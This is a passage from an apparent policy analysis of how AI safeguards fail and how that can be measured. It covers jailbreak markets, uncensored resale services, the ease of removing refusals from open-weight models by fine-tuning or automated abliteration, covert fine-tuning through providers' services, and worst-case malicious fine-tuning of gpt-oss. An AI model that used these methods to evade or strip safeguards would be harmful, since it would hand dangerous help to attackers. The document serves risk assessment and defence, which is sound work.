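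Public sharing has since become harder to follow. Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum in December 2025, and X's January 2026 terms of service forbid jailbreaking, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that Open Measures, which tracks online threats, found jailbreakers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. Closing a forum probably keeps some casual users from finding jailbreaks, but it also removes a place where providers could learn which ones people were using.

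Claims of a jailbreak can appear within a day of a model's release. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 came out, someone using a Russian-language persona on a dark-web forum claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics, and posted the complete jailbreak with a demonstration. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports the claim without confirming that the jailbreak worked. A user of another forum mentioned cheap jailbreaks for sale through Telegram channels and bots, but ZeroFox found Telegram offers only for older Claude models, not for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Such claims are therefore weak evidence that novices have a working jailbreak.

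Some sellers do the copying for the customer as well. Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that promises criminals unrestricted answers, appears in Google's results and has a public price list with five tiers. The security firm ThreatDown traced its main abilities to Grok, running on rented commercial services, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). Its customers need no skill with AI. To the model's provider, they may all look like one API customer. That would make individual users hard to identify, but a single ban could cut them all off, at least until the seller opened a new account.

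An earlier study, described in *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, found 212 such services, one of which earned more than $28,000 in two months. Of these, 198 ran on two ordinary platforms for sharing chatbots. The number of services probably overstates how much working help is for sale, since the security company Rapid7 warns that many are short-lived, deceptive or rebranded versions of others.

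### How quickly providers respond

Little public data exists on how jailbreaks are detected and fixed. The best-documented case is the jailbreak that led to the US government's order against Fable 5. By 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

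Discovery therefore took at most three days and repair up to 18. Novices had little chance to use the technique in between, because Anthropic had shut the model off for everyone. The case is unusually favourable, since the finders worked for a partner company and the government was pressing for a fix. The harm at stake was also small. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including an open-weight one, could find the same software flaws.

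Outsiders can't always tell whether a fix has worked. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Developers detect jailbreaks more slowly if the people who find them have nowhere to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* finds that most developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws. Anthropic opened a programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a finding, publish it after agreeing the timing with the company, and tell other developers whose models it also affects, since one company's fix doesn't protect the others' models. But the programme doesn't pay, and a finder who wants money may still prefer a buyer on Telegram. Clymer and colleagues imagine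 a developer that pays for reports and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might spend.

### Do jailbroken answers lose quality?

A jailbreak could get a model to answer but make the answer worse, for example because the model has to work through a distorted request. UK AISI finds that the universal jailbreaks it develops extract information about as accurate as what a similarly capable model gives without safeguards. The jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also seemed to preserve its scores on public hacking tests, and they kept working throughout long tasks in which the model used tools.

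These results come from jailbreaks by specialists who were looking for accurate answers. They don't show that a cheap jailbreak bought on Telegram preserves the quality of answers, and buyers may not be able to tell whether it does. The novices in the laboratory trial couldn't reliably spot wrong DNA sequences, even from models that complied with their requests.

A useful safeguard test would grade answers as well as count them. Clymer and colleagues suggest scoring each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), and they plot the total against the time each tester has spent. This gives much more information than the time of the first successful attack.

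### The expert or the novice?

For an app or an API, a test of how soon the safeguards will fail should stand for the most capable people likely to share the jailbreaks they find, including hobbyists and researchers who mean no harm. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are better than novices at getting past safeguards. After launch, these testers would also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on a novice's budget. A second test should then stand for the novice and estimate how much a failure will matter, by giving people with no special skill a working jailbreak and measuring what they get from it.

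A draft scale from Anthropic for rating hacking jailbreaks similarly scores "discoverability" and "ease of weaponization" separately. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and AI skill the attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. The scale also scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many kinds of task it works on. The sum of the four scores determines which of five levels the jailbreak gets, except that one that adds nothing to existing tools always gets the lowest.

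Under this scheme, a technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability. If somebody posts it publicly, it gets the full score, even though the model hasn't changed. A rating is therefore valid only for the day it is made. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November.

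### What users get without a jailbreak

Many dangerous answers need no jailbreak. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published a pilot test of how models respond to people planning terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each response was to a single written question, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The questions stated a harmful purpose, a harmless one such as research, or no purpose.

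Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that the models it tested fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. The organisation judged that about a third of all responses gave usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when requests with identical technical content stated a research purpose instead of a harmful one. This is the most important result for novices, because anyone can give a false reason. A test that uses only openly harmful requests would therefore greatly underestimate what a dishonest novice can get. Some of the increase may be deliberate, since refusing real researchers has drawbacks, but a model usually can't check who is asking.

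The models also refused about 80% of questions on explosives but about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax. Two Mistral models and two copies with their refusals removed ranked lowest. Those copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests, so the good rankings of some open-weight models apply only when users leave the safeguards in place.

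Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because the pilot was in English only, covered 26 of 151 kinds of misuse and gave each user one try. That description is reasonable for how often models comply, since a persistent user would get more answers. It is less clear that it fits uplift. The graders compared each response with what an automated web search could collect in a similar time, and a weak search would make the uplift look larger. They didn't compare it with other AI models, so the pilot doesn't measure marginal risk. No one tried to use the answers either, so the pilot measures uplift in information, which may be much larger than any uplift in what a person can do.

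The averages also depend on which models the organisation chose. If every model gave the same number of responses, the two altered copies would add about seven percentage points to overall compliance. Each model would have given about 93 responses, or three or four for each kind of misuse, which is too few to compare models on a single topic. Because the results combine open and closed models, they don't show what someone using a consumer app would get.

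A separate test of ten popular chatbots comes closer to that. Researchers wrote prompts about school shootings, bombings and other attacks, with clues to the user's motives. ASIS International reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Meta AI helped in 97% of responses and Perplexity in 100%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models. The percentages measure willingness to help more than uplift, because some of the help was easy to find elsewhere, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered to a user who had asked about school violence.

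## What does fine-tuning change, and who benefits from it?

A jailbreak doesn't change the model, and a provider can often block it. Someone with the weights can change the model itself so that it stops refusing. Fine-tuning can do this, and it can also teach a model dangerous things it didn't know. An attacker may want both, but removing refusals takes far fewer resources than adding dangerous knowledge.

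Removing refusals takes little work because safety training mostly changes what a model will say and leaves its knowledge in place. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses a request, as Stokel-Walker explains in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Adding an ability takes much more work. The trainer has to supply many correct examples of the dangerous task and judge whether the model has learned it properly. People who can't do the task themselves can rarely do either.

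Attackers can often skip the expensive step of training new skills into a model, because developers keep making their open models more capable for ordinary commercial reasons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Anyone who removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have had those skills without training the model to hack. A capable team might improve a model further by fine-tuning it, and OpenAI tried to measure how much this could add to its gpt-oss models before releasing them.

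### From specialists to hobbyists

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model, with ten training examples and a few dollars at most. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics card and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to about 1%. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a third team that fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 100 examples in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. The model then complied with nearly every unsafe request it had previously rejected.

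A hobbyist could have afforded any of these, but would still have needed to know how to prepare the data and run the training. A newer method, usually called abliteration, edits the weights directly, without further training. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) reports that this required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool automated the job. The tool can finish in a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

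Garcia and colleagues at 10a Labs, a security company, tracked stripped models on Hugging Face. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Some of this growth probably reflects the release of more and better base models, but the tool accounted for more than half of the new stripped models in early 2026.

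### Fine-tuning under a provider's checks

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's servers, where the provider can check both the training examples and the resulting model. These checks stop crude attempts, but skilled researchers have got past them. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions 99% of the time. Neither inspecting the training data nor screening the model's inputs and outputs would have caught it.

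Earlier fine-tuning attacks had often made the answers worse or removed only some of the refusals. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues avoided both problems in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025). They produced versions of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, through the companies' own fine-tuning services, that complied fully with requests for help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. More recent models seemed more vulnerable. Providers may have improved their checks since then, so the result is better evidence about the method than about any service on sale today.

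Provider checks on fine-tuning mainly raise the skill a customer needs to get around them. A safeguard test for a fine-tuning service should therefore represent people who are skilled with AI, since a novice would probably fail. The damage also spreads less than it does with open weights, because the customer can't publish the fine-tuned model and the provider can delete it.

### Very large open models

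Removing refusals is harder in larger models, but size hasn't prevented it. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, removed refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of fine-tuning GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. The model has nearly 11 times as many parameters as the Llama 2 model of 2023 and costs about six times as much to fine-tune. This comparison is rough because Vonk's figure comes from a personal blog and the methods may have differed. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a small criminal group could afford it.

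Removing the safety restrictions also seems to work. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers stripped them from GLM-5.3, which then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Other people had put stripped copies on Hugging Face by early October, within about six weeks of the model's release. One publisher claims that its copy refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

Removing refusals makes the most difference when the original refusals were strong. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3's were weak. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. They also compared a model with a hosted system,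 since Claude's safeguards include filters that can't be enforced on a downloaded model. Still, if the lower figure is about right, somebody willing to try a few times could get most answers from an unaltered GLM-5.3. A copy with its refusals removed would save them effort but give them little that was new.

### One person removes the safeguards for everyone

What it takes to remove a model's safeguards matters less than it seems to, because only one person has to do it. Someone with the necessary skill strips the model and republishes it as an uncensored derivative. Everyone else then needs only enough skill to download that copy or open an account with a host that runs it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a similar point when he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is some way from distributing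 stripped models to everyone on a mass scale.

If this is right, developers of open-weight models can't assume that novices are unable to fine-tune. They would have to give even the novices in a trial a model with its refusals already removed.

However, republication removes the need for skill with AI, but users still need knowledge of the relevant field. The people who gain most are probably those who have that knowledge but little skill with AI, such as Zhang's lone microbiologist. A programmer who could have removed the model's safeguards saves at most a few hours and some money. Complete novices get answers, but the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that many couldn't put them into practice.

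The argument also assumes that stripped copies are available, affordable to run, nearly as good as the originals and easy to find. The harm remains theoretical unless somebody uses them.

### How many copies exist

Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were tagged as having their safeguards removed. NPR reported about 600 for 2024, so the number grew roughly tenfold in two years.

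Academic counts are higher because they use broader definitions. Sokhansanj found 8,608 by September 2025, but the search terms included "roleplay", a common label for models unrelated to crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598, counting any model without proper safeguards, even one never trained to refuse. The most popular model on its list, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model of this kind.

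Between January 2024 and early March 2026, Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original removals and 8,164 copies repackaged in compressed form. An AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy, so these figures are approximate too.

All the counts support the premise that stripped models are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous those models are. An attacker who has one version of a weak model gains almost nothing from a thousand more, but might gain a lot from a single stripped copy of the most capable open model. The important figure for misuse is how soon a stripped copy follows each major release, which for GLM-5.3 was six weeks at most.

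### What it costs to run one

Most stripped models are small. In the data from Garcia and colleagues, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which suits a laptop or a gaming graphics card. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough.

That is true of the small models, but they are far less capable than the ones that worry governments. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards doesn't make it any smaller, so a novice usually can't run it at home.

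Hosts can close this gap, and more of them now offer uncensored models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and found only one uncensored model. By late 2026, there was more evidence that hosts offer them. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3 through a web browser or an API. The company says its service is for defenders who need to reproduce attacks. Another commercial host, described by Garcia and colleagues, paid a well-known hobbyist to make an uncensored model and charges $0.20 per million input tokens to use one. At that price, a thousand requests of a thousand tokens each would cost 20 cents, plus whatever the host charges for the answers.

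Anyone who uses a model through a hosting company gives up much of the privacy of open weights, and police can ask the company for records. For the largest models, republishing a version without refusals therefore gives control to a company that has chosen to remove them but may still monitor its customers for serious crime. Nobody else can control a small model that someone runs on their own laptop with the refusals removed, but it is also less capable.

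### Whether the answers get worse

Researchers have mostly measured whether stripped models comply. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues compared stripped models with their originals by measuring the share of harmful requests they answered without any refusal phrase. That share rose from about 21% to 78% after fine-tuning and from about 13% to 68% after weight editing. Compressing an already stripped model made little difference.

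A model's compliance rate is a poor guide to its usefulness. In Sokhansanj's test, some models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models with 70 billion, although larger models usually contain more knowledge. A small model may comply with every request but give mostly wrong answers.

The evidence on how removal affects quality is mixed. Earlier studies that Sokhansanj reviews found no substantial loss on general tests. Fafuła's *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports side effects on how models from several families make decisions. Removal can also make the very largest models noticeably worse. General tests also don't measure whether a model still gives accurate help with a long virology protocol, where one wrong step can ruin the result. An expert could notice the damage and try another copy, so a loss of quality protects against novices more than against experts.

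Removing refusals can also change a model's tone. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that some models with their refusals removed respond cheerfully to talk of building a bomb. He worries about how that encouragement affects someone with no other social contact. Trials that score only a plan's accuracy would miss this effect, which doesn't require a very capable model.

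### Finding a copy and keeping it online

Publishers want people to find their stripped models, so they put words like "uncensored" in the names. People who can't use Hugging Face have easier routes. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 110 mention a connection to Telegram, where a user can chat with a bot. Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were guiding beginners.

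Choosing a good fine-tuned model is harder than finding one. Users have thousands of versions to choose from and little information about them beyond the publishers' own claims, and a model may be popular because it writes erotic stories well.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Stripping a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break those rules, since the modified model may have other purposes. In early October the site removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that another stripped version from the same publisher was still available in November to users who accepted its conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and not others.

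Removing a stripped model from its original account does little once other accounts have copied it. Garcia and colleagues found that people repackage each stripped model 2.4 times on average. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. But a few accounts do most of the copying. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, and in Sokhansanj's data five accounts received about 61% of the downloads. If Hugging Face acted against those accounts, casual users would have a harder time finding stripped models, at least for a while, but a lot of harmless material would also be removed. On one of the three accounts, only 6% of more than 26,000 models were uncensored.

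None of this would stop someone who already has a copy or knows how to make one. Restricting distribution is effective against the least skilled users, who are the people the republication argument is about.

### Who uses them

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of safety-modified models up to September 2025, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Use has probably grown since. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* (2026) reports 22 million downloads in 30 days for about 6,000 models whose publishers describe them as free of guardrails.

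Download counts don't show how many people use these models or why, but much of the demand seems to have little to do with weapons or hacking. Lin and colleagues found 3,446 model descriptions that mentioned sexual or other adult role-play and 413 that mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Garcia and colleagues classified a quarter of the GitHub applications as explicitly malicious, a category that included fraud, hacking and malware. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), so few can have had a large following.

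Stripped models have legitimate users too. Schwartz mentions security research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police may use a stripped model to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of the automated removal tool compares AI to a search engine and told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may ask. That is an argument for letting people strip models, but even if it is right, republication still lets unskilled people use them.

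Evidence of serious misuse is thin. NPR cites a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Donweb, 2026) summarises the argument of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran at home, and a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it.

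### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering text related to biological threats from the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models knew much less about the filtered subjects and showed no loss of ability elsewhere.

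To test how long the effect of filtering lasted, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering makes the attacker's task much harder because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it that knowledge rather than just remove its refusals.

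The main known failure of filtering is that a filtered model can still use and explain dangerous information in documents that the user supplies or a connected search tool finds. This helps beginners less than it helps people who know which documents matter, but a good search tool may reduce that difference.

Filtering training data has other limits. GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times the size of the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens without making the model much less useful, but finding security flaws draws on the same skills as writing and debugging software, which is what most customers pay for. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judges that filtering can prevent misuse of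 open-weight models more robustly, but that protections for these models remain immature overall.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach keeps the knowledge but tries to make the safeguards hard to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights to make them less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed one such method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that its protections survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

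Later tests were less encouraging. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that defences of this type can look much stronger than they are, because modest changes to the attack may defeat them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reached a similar conclusion.

Some models may already be harder to alter. Sokhansanj reports that Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of safety-modified models before March 2025 and 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialised training may have embedded its safeguards more deeply. This is weak evidence, because people may simply have preferred other models.

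These defences must meet a very high standard, because one that stops 99% of the people who try to break it still fails against ordinary users once the other 1% publish their results. Suppose tamper-resistant training raised the cost of stripping a model of its safeguards from $1,200 to $120,000. Nearly every hobbyist would give up, but a seller could spread the cost over many customers, as with jailbreaks, and a single team, whether public-spirited or malicious, could give the stripped model away.

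### Whom each defence would stop

The table applies these results to the four types of actor that Tse and colleagues distinguish. The entries are inferences, because no study has tested all the defences against all four.

| Defence | Ordinary users | Skilled developers | Professional teams | Well-resourced actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Hinders them until they find a jailbreak or a stripped copy | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
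| Tamper-resistant training | Hinders them until someone publishes a stripped copy | May stop those who rely on standard tools | Delays them | Little effect |
| Filtering biological data | Stops many, unless they supply the missing information | Makes removing refusals much less useful, with the same exception | Forces them to find data and retrain | Delays them |
| Removing stripped copies from platforms | Stops some casual users | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

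Filtering does best on this table because it still works after somebody has removed the refusals. A team could undo filtering too, by training the missing knowledge back into a model and publishing it. That team would need expertise in both biology and AI, and would have to be willing to give strangers a model that helps with biological weapons. Far fewer people meet those conditions than can spend a few minutes running a free tool that removes refusals.

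A developer has to filter the data before training a model on it, so attackers could keep using older, unfiltered models as long as those were good enough.

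## How is the strongest user of open weights simulated?

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access to the model's existing knowledge, and a capable team could also try to add to that knowledge through further training. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs some idea of how dangerous such a team could make the model. The most direct way to find out is malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer retrains its own model to comply with harmful requests and to be as good as possible at harmful tasks, then tests the result without releasing it.

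The main published example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released on 5 August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) notes that developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger from how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it. The study used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre graphics card.

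### The attacker OpenAI assumed

The assumed attacker has technical expertise, knows machine learning and can collect data on the harmful subject. They also have strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. However, they can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues describe the attacker fairly well on two of Zhang's six attributes. The attacker's money falls in the fourth of five tiers, and their skill with AI in the fourth or fifth. Wallace and colleagues don't say how many people the attacker has or how long they can take. The attacker can collect biological data but may still not know much biology.

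OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which the attacker's seven-figure budget could cover. The assumption that this attacker can't train such a model therefore depends mostly on their lack of expertise and data, and on the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run.

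The testers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so they were probably better at fine-tuning than most attackers with this budget. That is reasonable in a worst-case estimate, where overestimating attackers' skill is safer than underestimating it.

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology by giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. In the study's scenario, therefore, a multimillion-dollar team alters the model and a novice uses it. That makes sense if the team publishes its work, but no novices took part in the study. Wallace and colleagues compared the model's scores on automated tests with experts' scores, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models suggests that good written answers don't necessarily get a novice through the practical work.

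### Removing refusals and adding skill

To remove the refusals, the team rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The team then tried to make the model more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist data. Early experiments showed the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team made extra training data for that skill. For hacking, the team had the model practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a set of security tools, and blocked websites that published the solutions.

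Four of OpenAI's tests covered biology. One consisted of long questions about every stage of a biological attack, and another tested tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In ProtocolQA, the model had to identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench used the same task with 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that are not available online. The hacking tests were professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a whole attack.

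The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, with three leading open models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with human experts.

| Test | Against o3 | Against other open models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological attacks | Lower | No clear difference | Above their score of about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Above a strong individual (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
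| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the 54% baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong individual (36.4%) |
| Professional hacking challenges | Three points lower | Not compared | Not measured |
| Simulated networks | Both zero without hints | Not compared | Not measured |

The one-point lead over o3 is not reliable. The model card, which reports results for the release version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too.

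In biology, fine-tuning raised scores a lot on some tests, but partly because the model stopped refusing. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long questions about attacks because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Web access also helped. Extra training on protocol errors did not bring the model up to expert level at finding them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests for OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

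In hacking, the fine-tuning helped very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and searching the web helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. They point out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on their own machines when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live network.

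OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, even after this training. The company also judged that the release was unlikely to advance open models' biological abilities significantly, because existing open models scored nearly as well on most tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### What METR asked for

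OpenAI had outsiders review its method before the release. One of them, METR, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while METR counted eight. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations.

In its review, METR could suggest better elicitation or additional tests, but only ones that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. It did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

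Some of the advice improved the study. For example, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, and it added the training data on protocol errors.

METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR pressed it, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

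OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so a model's classification might depend on that one test. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measures something the other tests miss. The results on TroubleshootingBench support that decision, since o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss both fell short of strong experts there too. But without seeing the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to being too dangerous to publish.

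OpenAI also declined to measure how well an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. It argued that it would learn little, because closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions. That is a fair objection to using those questions, but skipping the measurement leaves out an attacker who uses the best closed model for everything it will answer and an altered open model for the rest.

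### The biology start-up

In a footnote, METR mentions a case the study did not cover, in which a biology start-up does major retraining on gpt-oss and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, and METR was not asked to assess actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

The start-up wouldn't have to intend any harm. It would have biologists, perhaps its own laboratory data, and a commercial reason to make the model as useful as possible for laboratory work. If it published the resulting model, an attacker would only need to remove any remaining refusals. The attacker's budget would then be a poor guide to their model's capability.

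Republishing a stripped model gives everyone access to the knowledge already in the original, whereas the start-up would be adding knowledge. Far fewer organisations can add knowledge, but the limit on OpenAI's simulated attacker makes sense only if none of them publishes its work. Companies routinely adapt open models and publish the results, and outsiders can't easily tell which results would help with a weapon.

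Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary scientific fine-tuning could unintentionally increase a model's dangerous abilities. They add that their method may miss gains from further pre-training, the stage in which a model learns most of its facts from large amounts of text. An attacker could, for instance, train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A start-up doing major retraining would probably also add a lot of biological text.

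Some evidence suggests that adding text back would not help much. OpenAI had cut several of its biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. The partial filtering apparently gave little protection, unlike the much more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The comparison doesn't show what a company could add with new laboratory data that OpenAI never had.

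### Marginal risk and the sum of small steps

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk than in its earlier releases, because it could not fix anything after publishing the weights. It argued that if attackers can already download a model nearly as good, withholding gpt-oss would deprive them of very little. This is reasonable as a judgement about one release, and it was also fairly cautious. OpenAI had fine-tuned its own model but not the competing ones, so it probably overstated its lead.

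But the comparison depends heavily on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests, and OpenAI cites them as evidence that gpt-oss would not advance the field much. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, though the model itself had not changed. The next developer could likewise include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

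Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a hundred-point test of dangerous biology. After ten releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher, although every developer could truthfully report only a small increase. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this, and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release.

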